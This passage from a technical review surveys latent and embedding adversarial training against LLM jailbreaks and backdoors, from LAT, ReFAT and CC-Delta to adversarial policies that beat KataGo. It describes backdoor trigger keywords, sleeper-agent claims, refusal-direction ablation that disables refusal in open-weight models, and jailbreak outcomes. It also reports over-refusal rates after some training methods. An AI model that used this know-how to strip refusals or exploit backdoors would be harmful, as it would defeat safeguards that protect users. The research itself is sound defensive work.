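With Llama-2-7B-chat, which method worked better depended on the training data. The researchers taught the model to answer eight keywords with nonsense, then trained it on one of two sets of harmless conversations. LAT was better at removing the backdoors with one set, while embedding perturbations were better at removing the same backdoors with the other. Under some settings, all the methods made a backdoor stronger. These tests measured only the probability the model assigned to certain texts, and didn't include jailbreaks.

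LAT also had an extra setting to tune in the comparison, the choice of which layer to perturb. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept those that gave both good clean performance and good robustness. A developer can't tune the layer this way for a failure that nobody has foreseen. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that LAT is less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and takes more effort to configure.

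### Tests on jailbreaks, backdoors and dangerous knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the targeted version on jailbreaks. They started with refusal training, which teaches a model to prefer refusals to harmful answers, and perturbed the embeddings and four inner layers during it. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. AutoPrompt is another token-level attack, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of the model complying.

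| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The table doesn't separate the effect of the latent perturbations from that of the embedding perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues did compare the two on Llama-2-7B, where adding latent perturbations gave the best average robustness. The resulting model also did at least as well as one trained with R2D2 on all but one measure, and its training took about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

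The attacks' true success rates are probably lower than those in the table. A language model graded the answers, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers it counted as harmful were not. But they also found successful jailbreaks by hand, including a question that began with an interest in 20th-century history and ended by asking how to make a Molotov cocktail.

The backdoor tests used five 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully when a keyword appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that a developer knew roughly what the harmful behaviour was but did not know the keyword. They trained the models using direct preference optimisation (DPO), both with and without LAT. DPO teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows four of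 the five models.

| Keyword | Before training, with keyword | DPO, with keyword | DPO and LAT, with keyword | DPO and LAT, without keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |

LAT helped far more than DPO alone, and DPO alone made the fifth model's backdoor stronger. But the keywords still made answers less safe, especially in the third model, as the last two columns show. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. This claim goes beyond their evidence, since they tested single keywords and not other triggers, such as signs of a particular year.

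They also used LAT to make models forget dangerous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. Retraining the models for up to 20 steps on two examples of the forgotten material restored 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained to forget without LAT, and 59.9% in models trained to forget with it. Since so much knowledge returned so quickly, LAT seems to have suppressed a large part of it rather than removed it.

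### Why should changing embeddings protect against changed words?

CAT trains on embeddings that may not correspond to any token, yet it makes models more resistant to attacks made of real tokens. Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation for a much simpler network. Their model receives $N$ worked examples of a linear regression problem and has to predict the answer to a new one. A matrix $W$ turns each example into an embedding, and training perturbs these embeddings by up to $\varepsilon$. The attacker later changes the last $M$ examples themselves, each by up to $\rho$, much as GCG adds tokens to the end of a prompt. The expected error under attack is at most

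$$O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Larger perturbations in training make the denominator bigger and the bound smaller. If the smallest singular value is 1, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 2 increases the denominator from 1 to 17.

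The bound explains why the method could work but doesn't predict how well it will work on a chatbot. It applies to a linear network and a simplified training objective, and its second term remains however large $\varepsilon$ is. The attacker in the theorem also changes numbers continuously rather than choosing tokens from a fixed list.

Fu and Wang used the bound to design ER-CAT, which penalises variation among the singular values of the embedding matrix. On Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded 41.0% of the time before training, 23.6% after CAT and 15.6% after ER-CAT. On Vicuna-7B, ER-CAT was slightly less robust than CAT (attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time, against 12.6%) but preserved far more of the model's usefulness. The original Vicuna beat a reference model's answers 76.9% of the time, compared with 36.7% after CAT and 65.1% after ER-CAT.

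These results only weakly support the theory. ER-CAT also used a smaller $\alpha$ than CAT, 0.1 instead of 0.5, so it put less weight on safety relative to normal answers. That alone might explain some of the extra usefulness. Varying the strength of the new penalty fivefold had little consistent effect, and on Llama-3.1-8B, ER-CAT made the model less useful than CAT did.

### Harder examples and more varied perturbations

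Two other methods change which failures the training emphasises. WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keeps the embedding perturbations but gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. This is a form of distributionally robust training, which prepares a model for the least favourable mix of examples within some distance of the training data. WARDEN replaces the average loss with an expression whose main part is

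$$\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\right)$$

Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. The harder example gets 55% of the weight when $\tau = 10$, close to the 50% it would get in an ordinary average, and 88% when $\tau = 1$. WARDEN adjusts $\tau$ during training.

On Mistral-7B, WARDEN cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack to 5.6%, compared with 10.0% for CAT. On Llama-3-8B, one variant of WARDEN cut it from 6.25% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless questions. Another variant reduced it to 4.5% and kept the model about as useful as CAT did. Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on 40 harmful requests, so small differences are weak evidence.

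In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier forms of LAT prepare a model for too few kinds of failure. Targeted LAT pushes each prompt towards one fixed harmful answer. Refusal feature adversarial training removes a single direction associated with refusal, which tends to produce direct compliance. Real jailbreaks also produce harmful role-play, code and answers in other languages.

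Their method searches for $K$ directions at once. It adds each direction $v_k$ to the activations of an early layer and measures the average change $c_k$ in a later layer over a batch of harmful prompts. It chooses the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix $C = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. For two changes of length 3, the nuclear norm is 6 if they are at right angles but only about 4.2 if they are identical. The search therefore favours directions with strong, distinct effects that are consistent across prompts. The trainer then teaches the model to refuse under all of these directions.

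Chen and colleagues report that this produces a wider range of harmful answers during training and makes models more resistant to jailbreaks with little loss of usefulness. Their search also uses the internals more than ordinary LAT does, because it targets a pattern of activations in a later layer instead of the output loss. It relies on a general finding that early layers mostly represent meaning and later ones determine behaviour, but nobody has to interpret the directions it finds.

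### What happens to refusal inside the model

If LAT removed the mechanism behind a failure, the network's internals should be different. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) examines the refusal feature, the direction in activation space that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. It compares this feature in the original Llama-2-7B-chat with the same feature in versions trained using untargeted LAT and embedding perturbations.

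The researchers expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, but it concentrated refusal in fewer. They took the differences between the activations for harmful and harmless instructions and calculated how much of the variation lay along the two most important directions. These accounted for about 74% in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original and 49% in the embedding-trained model. Most of the increase came from the second direction, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%.

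Abbas and colleagues then removed the refusal feature from each model's activations and sent each model 520 harmful requests. The removal replaces each activation $x$ with $x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x)$, where $\hat r$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, so nothing remains along that direction. The LAT model refused 16.9% of the requests, the original 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The confidence intervals for the LAT model and the original overlap, so LAT may not have weakened the model, but LAT clearly did worse than embedding perturbations. The direction from the LAT model was also the most effective at disabling refusal in all three models.

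This attack requires access to the activations, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can carry it out, but a person typing into a chatbot can't. Casper and colleagues say they don't aim to protect against it. The result shows that training against perturbations in one layer doesn't guarantee resistance to a different change elsewhere in the network, though it covers only one model and one way of disabling refusal.

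### Can training against impossible activations help?

The main objection to LAT is that its perturbations may produce activations that no input could cause. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows only finitely many prompts of 20 tokens (about $10^{90}$), but activations can vary continuously, so almost no perturbed activation can be reached exactly. Training might therefore make a model worse to protect it from activations that can't occur, while missing the ones that attackers can cause.

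Whether a prompt can produce the exact perturbed activations matters less than whether training on them protects the model. In the backdoor example, no prompt may ever set $h$ to 0.97, but training against 0.97 would still protect the model when the trigger sets it to 1. The objection is stronger when a perturbation combines signals that never occur together. Casper and colleagues kept perturbed activations between the lowest and highest values in the current batch, to avoid irrelevant regions. But if two units each range from 0 to 1 and are never both high, these limits would still allow the adversary to set both to 1.

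Casper and colleagues reply that LAT can cover failures developers haven't found because it includes unreachable activations. If a model behaves well for every activation within a region, it behaves well for every real input whose activations fall in that region. The logic is sound, but the guarantee holds only if the activations caused by the real trigger or jailbreak lie within $\varepsilon$ of those for the training prompt, and PGD finds the worst perturbation in the region. Normally, nobody can check either condition.

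Fu and Wang's theory doesn't settle the matter, because their assumptions largely remove the problem. Their embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs, so as long as the smallest singular value of $W$ is above zero, every change to the embedding corresponds to some change to the input, though that input change may exceed the attacker's limit. Swapping real tokens can't produce every change to the embedding, and the inner layers of a language model are even further from the case they analyze.

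There is some evidence that LAT makes models worse. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) compared LAT and CAT on two models. LAT almost eliminated successful jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 78% to 13%. On Llama-3-8B, that share fell only from 99% to 92%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 75% to 46%. Scores on MMLU, the benchmark Sheshadri and colleagues had used, fell by less than two points and so showed little of this damage.

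Impossible activations may not have caused these losses. LAT also trains on thousands of refusals, which can make a model refuse too often even without perturbations. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama-2 model still complied with 96% of harmless requests. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same data with and without perturbations, then compare a wide range of abilities.

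There is stronger evidence that the perturbations miss real attacks, at least for embeddings. After Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with CAT, direct harmful requests succeeded 2.5% of the time, while GCG succeeded 22.5% of the time. MixAT, which trains on rewritten prompts as well as embedding perturbations, reduced the average success rate over four attacks to 1.25%, compared with 7.5% for CAT. Training on real text therefore seems to add something that embedding perturbations don't provide. In tests by Le and colleagues, CAT raised PAIR's success rate against Llama-2-7B from 15% to 37%. Fu and Wang found that it fell from 24.2% to 13.4% on the same base model, so the outcome depends heavily on how people train and test the model.

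Many of the attacks that LAT blocked were real prompts not used in training, which is evidence in its favour. In tests by Le and colleagues, PAIR succeeded against the LAT version of Llama-3-8B only 2% of the time, compared with 26% for the CAT version and 25% for the original. Perturbing deeper layers may help here because PAIR rewords the whole request, and deeper layers represent meaning more abstractly than embeddings do.

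Le and colleagues applied LAT to 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", and trained the model to agree with the good traits and disagree with the bad ones despite the perturbations. Although the training data contained no harmful requests, GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 27% to zero and PAIR's fell from 25% to 3%. On Llama-2-7B, the version that preserved the model's usefulness reduced GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%. Reversing the desired answers removed most of the benefit, so the choice of statements mattered. Measuring how much the latent perturbations contributed would also require training on the same statements without them.

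These experiments test the objection indirectly, by measuring how the trained model behaves. A more direct test would record how successful jailbreaks change the activations, then check whether those changes lie within the limit used in training and whether the perturbations found by PGD point in similar directions. If the directions differed, a developer could restrict the search to changes that real prompts can produce. Hubinger's version of relaxed adversarial training would give less weight to situations that are unlikely to arise. LAT limits only the length of a change, to at most $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't distinguish plausible changes from impossible ones of the same length.

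## Can knowledge of a mechanism replace or shrink the search?

If researchers knew how successful jailbreaks change a model's activations, they could make that change directly during training and skip the search. Yu and colleagues tried this with refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). They found that several kinds of jailbreak weaken the refusal feature, the direction in activation space that separates refused requests from answered ones. ReFAT removes this feature during training and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without it. Each training step takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for LAT.

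### Finding and removing the refusal feature

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of chatbot safety across languages, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing one direction from a chatbot's activations made it answer harmful requests, and that adding it made the chatbot refuse harmless ones.

Finding the direction takes only averages and a subtraction. Yu and colleagues ran 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions through each model, such as requests for help with making a bomb and with making a cake. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's message, just before the model starts to answer. The refusal feature at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two averages:

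$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_{harmful}|}\sum_{x \in D_{harmful}} h^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{harmless}|}\sum_{x \in D_{harmless}} h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

To remove the feature from an activation $h$, Yu and colleagues subtract everything along its unit direction $\hat r$, as Abbas and colleagues later did, but then add $\bar r_{harmless}$, the average amount of the feature in harmless prompts:

$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h) + \bar r_{harmless}$$

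Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average is (6, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal feature is then (5, 0), and $\hat r$ is (1, 0). If a harmful request has the activation (7, 3), removal changes it to (1, 3), so the first number matches the harmless average. Setting the first number to zero would instead give (0, 3), which might be unlike anything the model normally computes. In Llama-3-8B, harmless prompts have values well away from zero along this direction, and zeroing the feature noticeably damaged performance in early tests.

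### Do jailbreaks really suppress it?

Yu and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm) and a fixed set of jailbreak templates written by people. For the requests that each attack jailbroke, they measured how the attack had changed the average activation. With all four attacks, the change pointed away from the refusal feature much more than chance would predict, in all but the earliest layers. This is informative because the prompts look so different, ranging from GCG's added strings of near-gibberish to PAIR's fluent text.

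To test whether the change caused the failures, they reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the feature at its average level on plain harmful requests. All four attacks then succeeded far less often. The models still worked normally on other tasks, and Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell only from 65.9% to 65.5%.

This is good evidence that the feature matters, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks work only by suppressing it. Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it might also stop a jailbreak that works in another way.

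The results in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) seem to conflict with this account. The paper compares the features active in Llama-2-7B-chat for 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one attack. Changes in how strongly features influenced one another along the network's main paths predicted whether an attack succeeded (correlation 0.46), but the number of features the attack suppressed did not (−0.13). Switching off the top three features stopped none of the four successful attacks.

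However, the harmless prompts were often about unrelated topics. One pair consisted of a question about photosynthesis and an order to ignore all training. The photosynthesis question should activate few safety features, so an attack would have little to suppress. Yu and colleagues compared the same harmful request with and without the attack, which is a better test of suppression. Four successes are also too few to conclude much about what makes jailbreaks work.

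Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the feature approximates the worst possible perturbation, but their evidence for this is weaker. They ranked the refusal feature against 99 random directions of the same length by how far each shifted the model from refusing towards complying. Refusal features from the last few layers ranked near the top. But Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a random direction in a space that large will seldom have much effect on any particular behaviour. A comparison with perturbations found by PGD would have been a much harder test.

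### Training without an inner search

ReFAT minimises

$$-\,p\,\mathbb{E}\log P_\theta(y_r \mid x_r, H - R)\;-\;(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\log P_\theta(y_r \mid x_r, H)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\log P_\theta(y_u \mid x_u, H)$$

Here $x_r$ is a harmful request and $y_r$ a refusal, and $x_u$ is a harmless request and $y_u$ a helpful answer. $H$ is the model's activations, and $R$ is the refusal features of the chosen layers. The first two terms reward the model for refusing with and without these features, and the third keeps it helpful.

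Every four steps, the trainer recomputes the feature from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests, because its direction changes as the weights change. With probability $p = 0.5$, it then removes the feature from the activations of the harmful requests in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers, before updating the weights as usual. After training, the model runs with unmodified activations.

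The 64 extra prompts every four steps average 16 per step, half of the 32-prompt batch used for Llama-3-8B. This accounts for the extra half of a forward pass. Finding the feature requires no gradients, so it adds no backward passes.

The table shows how much computation each method takes on Llama-3-8B and the share of harmful requests that succeeded. The last column is for an attacker who can remove the refusal feature from the model's internals.

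| Training | Forward / backward passes | Direct request | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Feature removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.07% | 7.13% | 53.3% |
| Refusal training | 1 / 1 | 4.91% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.45% | 7.22% | 50.8% |
| R2D2 | 2,566 / 6 | 4.77% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.30% | 6.27% | 43.9% |
| CAT (embeddings) | 11 / 11 | 7.39% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.77% | 7.98% | 36.5% |
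| LAT | 11 / 11 | 3.25% | 9.06% | 20.7% | 0.10% | 6.27% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 1.5 / 1 | 7.60% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.85% | 5.54% | 10.4% |

ReFAT did best against PAIR, the human templates and feature removal, though its training had included feature removal. LAT did best against GCG, AutoDAN and direct requests. ReFAT was worse at refusing direct requests than any other trained model, including the one with ordinary refusal training. The average success rate of the four attacks that change the prompt was 7.8% against ReFAT, 9.0% against LAT, 9.2% against CAT and 12.4% against R2D2.

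The differences between the first three are too small to show which is most robust. Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT's settings on a small set of requests but used the default settings for CAT and R2D2. For LAT, they tested a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had already trained. On the other two models, though, ReFAT beat CAT in seven of eight comparisons using prompt-based attacks. On Mistral-7B, PAIR succeeded 21.8% of the time after ReFAT, less than half as often as after CAT. The Llama-3-8B model also stayed useful, with an MMLU score of 65.2%, and it answered 97.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

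R2D2 takes about 1,030 times as many forward and backward passes as ReFAT (2,572 versus 2.5), according to Yu and colleagues' table. They give the ratio for total passes as 1,700, which is correct only for forward passes. LAT and CAT take 8.8 times as many total passes as ReFAT.

ReFAT's advantage over LAT is smaller when measured in operations. A ReFAT step takes $7ND$ operations ($3ND$ for the forward passes and $4ND$ for the backward pass), and a step with a ten-step PGD search takes 6.6 times as many. Even with the operations for finding the feature included, this is most of the 7.7-fold speedup that would be possible if the search took no computation.

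ReFAT is strong evidence for Nitishinskaya's proposal because it uses a fact about the activations to replace a compute-heavy search. But it doesn't help developers discover new kinds of failure. They must already know what the model should refuse, and they need sets of harmful and harmless prompts that differ mainly in that respect.

### Is refusal a single direction?

GCG still found prompts that jailbroke the ReFAT model, and many of them changed the style of language in its responses. One response was an apology in Italian followed by code for getting past a website's security checks. Another gave hacking advice in slangy English. Yu and colleagues suspect that the feature transfers poorly to such language because they computed it from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied prompts.

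Later work supports this suggestion. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of vague questions and of requests for things a chatbot can't do. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. At a similarity of 0.5, removing one direction leaves 87% of the other's length, so a model could still use most of it.

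They then removed each direction and counted how many refusals turned into answers, testing on prompts of every kind. On Llama-3-8B, removing a direction computed from one kind of refusal changed 14–39% of the refusals, while removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds changed 69.5%. On Gemma-2-9B, removing the mixed direction changed 81.1%, and removing any other direction changed at most 14.1%. The choice of prompts used to compute the direction therefore matters a lot, even if the trainer removes only one direction.

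Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why a mixed direction works so well. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. The team found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of features tied to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. A mixed direction presumably captures more of the shared core.

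Even for harmful requests alone, refusal doesn't seem to depend on only one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ for which every combination $\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N$ also controls refusal, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. These combinations form a cone. All the models tested had cones of up to five dimensions. A model that has learned to refuse without $b_1$ might still fail to refuse when an attack suppresses $b_2$.

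Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *Minionese* describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and another for refusal at a token just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful. This might help explain why ReFAT works. When the model loses the most obvious signal, it may learn to base its refusals on information about harm that the jailbreak leaves intact.

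The training method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) removes every refusal direction found so far and trains the model to refuse without them, which should force it to develop another mechanism. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) instead varied the openings of the refusals that a model learned from. With eight different openings, removing the refusal direction lowered the model's refusal rate by as much as 55 percentage points during training, compared with 37.5 points with 16 openings. A developer can vary the openings without knowing the model's internals, though showing the benefit required an attack on those internals.

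More detailed knowledge doesn't always produce a better defence. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) compared three ways of removing refusal directions from Llama-3-8B during training. Removing one fixed direction, combined with training examples containing harmful prefixes, balanced robustness and general ability better than removing separate directions for each layer or recomputing directions during training, as ReFAT does. If that holds for other models, developers may need to find the direction only once.

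### Searching on a smaller copy of the model

Knowing which parts of a model matter can also reduce the computation needed for each step of a search. He et al. ran LAT's inner search on a surrogate, a copy of the model without its least important neurons. They then trained the full model with the resulting perturbation applied.

They removed neurons only from the MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. These blocks hold about two-thirds of the parameters. To decide which neurons to keep, they gave neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ the score

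$$s_{\ell,j} = \sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t \left| a^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a^{(\ell)}_{t,j}} \right|$$

where $a^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(x)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, and the sums run over the tokens of a small sample of training examples. A neuron with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.01 gets 0.05 from that token. Another with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4 gets 0.20, because changing it would affect the loss far more.

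He and colleagues tested the method on classifiers built from language models. The main task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacks added ten tokens to the end of a review. The table shows how the share of neurons removed from Pythia-1.4B's surrogate affected GCG's success rate against the trained classifier. Without adversarial training, GCG succeeded 97% of the time.

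| MLP neurons removed | GCG success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 75% | 95% |

Removing a quarter of the neurons therefore reduced robustness only slightly, but removing half made the training almost useless. The scoring rule was just as important. GCG succeeded 95% of the time when He and colleagues removed a random quarter of the neurons, and 97% of the time when they kept the neurons whose average activity differed most between positive and negative reviews. Researchers also use a difference in averages to find the refusal feature, but here it was no better than choosing at random. It shows which neurons respond differently to the two kinds of review, but not which ones an attack can use to change the answer.

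They estimate that removing 25% of the neurons cut the operations in a training step by about 20%. This is slightly more than one would expect, since the neurons hold two-thirds of the parameters, so removing a quarter of them removes only 17% of the total, and the surrogate is used only for the search.

The full method combines the surrogate with a way of updating the model that takes less compute. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, limited to 64 directions, to the activations at one layer. The correction has to cover many tokens near the end of the text. GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token, and 26% when it covered the last 20. The table compares the full method with LAT on film reviews. The random attack keeps trying random sets of ten tokens.

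| Model | Method | GCG | Random tokens | Trillion operations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAT | 2% | 0% | 167.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Surrogate and small correction | 15% | 5% | 139.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LAT | 10% | 6% | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Surrogate and small correction | 26% | 38% | 39.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | LAT | 14% | 1% | 28.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Surrogate and small correction | 33% | 14% | 19.6 |

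On average, the new method took 29.6% fewer operations, but it produced less robust models in all six comparisons. It did better than LAT on two other tasks with Pythia-1.4B. After training with the new method, GCG succeeded on 8% of emails in a spam-filtering task, compared with 29% after LAT, and on 52% of examples in a password-checking task, compared with 88%. R2D2 did far better on the password task, at 4%. The new method also needed 57–74% less GPU memory than LAT, which could matter more than the saved operations to a developer with limited hardware.

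Running LAT with fewer search steps would be a simpler way to save computation. Under He and colleagues' cost formula, cutting the search on Llama-3.1-8B from eight steps to six would reduce LAT to 138.7 trillion operations, slightly below the new method. They didn't test this, so it isn't clear that the surrogate is worth using on that model.

He and colleagues call their surrogate circuit-guided, but it is much less specific than the circuits interpretability researchers usually look for. It keeps three-quarters of the MLP neurons and all of the attention components, which move information between tokens, and building it doesn't require working out what any of these parts do. The researchers expect the savings to carry over to chatbots, but it is an open question whether the robustness would too.

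### Using features at run time

If a jailbreak works by suppressing certain features, a developer could restore them while the model is running and skip adversarial training. Yu and colleagues did this in their restoration test for prompts they already knew to be jailbreaks. A deployed model would have to apply the change to every prompt, including harmless ones.

When Joad and colleagues added a refusal direction to every prompt, Llama-3-8B refused more harmless requests. It originally refused half of the harmless requests in the test set, and this rose to between 70% and 100%, depending on the direction. The 11 directions mainly changed the wording of the refusals. One made the model stress that it wasn't human, and others made it moralise.

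Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, tried to be more selective with a method called CC-Delta. They placed harmful requests, word for word, inside jailbreak templates and used a sparse autoencoder to measure how the templates changed the features on the requests' own tokens. They kept the features that changed most consistently and calculated the average change in each. While the model runs, CC-Delta shifts these features back by that amount, multiplied by an adjustable strength.

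For example, the top-ranked feature in Llama-3.1-8B had an average activation of 11.9 on plain requests and 2.7 on requests inside a jailbreak. At a strength of 1, CC-Delta therefore adds 9.2 to it. Because the shifts are the same for every token, a developer can combine them into a single vector $v$ in advance and replace each activation $h$ with $h + v$. Adding $v$ takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per token, whereas running the autoencoder takes about one to two milliseconds.

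The next table compares CC-Delta with other defences against 12 jailbreaks, seven of which its developers hadn't used to choose the features. The first number in each cell is a safety score, which is higher when the model's answers are less harmful. The second is the average of three measures of usefulness. Like CC-Delta, dense steering adds a fixed vector, but it computes the vector from the activations without an autoencoder. For both methods, the table shows the safest setting that lowered no measure of usefulness by more than 10 points. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content.

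| Defence | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 / 74.2 | 56.2 / 84.4 | 67.5 / 84.2 | 53.3 / 84.7 |
| Reminder in the prompt | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 64.1 / 85.1 |
| Dense steering | 60.4 / 70.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 57.3 / 80.8 |
| CC-Delta | 63.3 / 70.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 70.4 / 79.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 83.2 / 34.6 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 86.2 / 50.7 |
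| LAT | 91.3 / 65.5 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

CC-Delta was safer than dense steering on all four models, though only barely on Gemma-2-9B. But on Llama-3.1-8B, reminding the model in the prompt to behave responsibly made it safer than CC-Delta did, with no loss of usefulness. LAT was the safest defence on three of the models, but it made Llama-3.1-8B almost useless. On Qwen2.5-7B, LAT beat CC-Delta on both safety and usefulness.

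CC-Delta did better against PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the model's answers. PAIR reduced Llama-3.1-8B's safety score to 17. When no measure of usefulness was allowed to fall by more than 25 points, CC-Delta raised the score to 67, while dense steering raised it to only 18. When the limit was 10 points, CC-Delta raised it to 32. OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks prompts without changing the model, raised it to 36, although Assogba and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless prompts the filter would block.

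The features do little to explain why jailbreaks work. In Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks weakened all of the top 25 features, which fits Yu and colleagues' account of suppression. But automatic descriptions link the top feature to free speech law, and others to musicians, healthy drinks and Java programming. Assogba and colleagues chose the features by statistics alone, so CC-Delta is another case of using a model's internals without understanding them.

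Unlike ReFAT, CC-Delta doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the added vector. They would have to retrain a ReFAT model or find another way around its defences. Neither team compared the two methods, so for a model that only its developer can run, it isn't known whether training the model to withstand losing a feature works better than restoring the feature.

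## Does training on more adversarial examples make a model safer?

A faster search lets a developer train on more adversarial examples, and the attacks that produced them then usually succeed less often. Training may have removed the failure, or it may have corrected the model's behaviour only on the kinds of input that the search found, while others still cause the failure. The model may also have learned to recognise the attack and behave well whenever it detects it, as Redwood suspected of its injury classifier. The original attack's success rate falls in all three cases, so developers can't tell from it which one occurred.

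### Retraining a Go program

The board game Go should be a favourable setting for adversarial training, because an opponent can only make legal moves, the winner is clear, and the best programs play far better than people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

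The adversary was a second network that started with random weights and learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients, and nobody had to understand how either network worked.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it exploited a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. The new adversary won 95.7%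 of games at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program, it won 72% even at ten million visits, which take KataGo over an hour per move. It still loses to human amateurs because it isn't good at Go in general.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the adversary lost all 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. But after the adversary was trained further against the retrained versions, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

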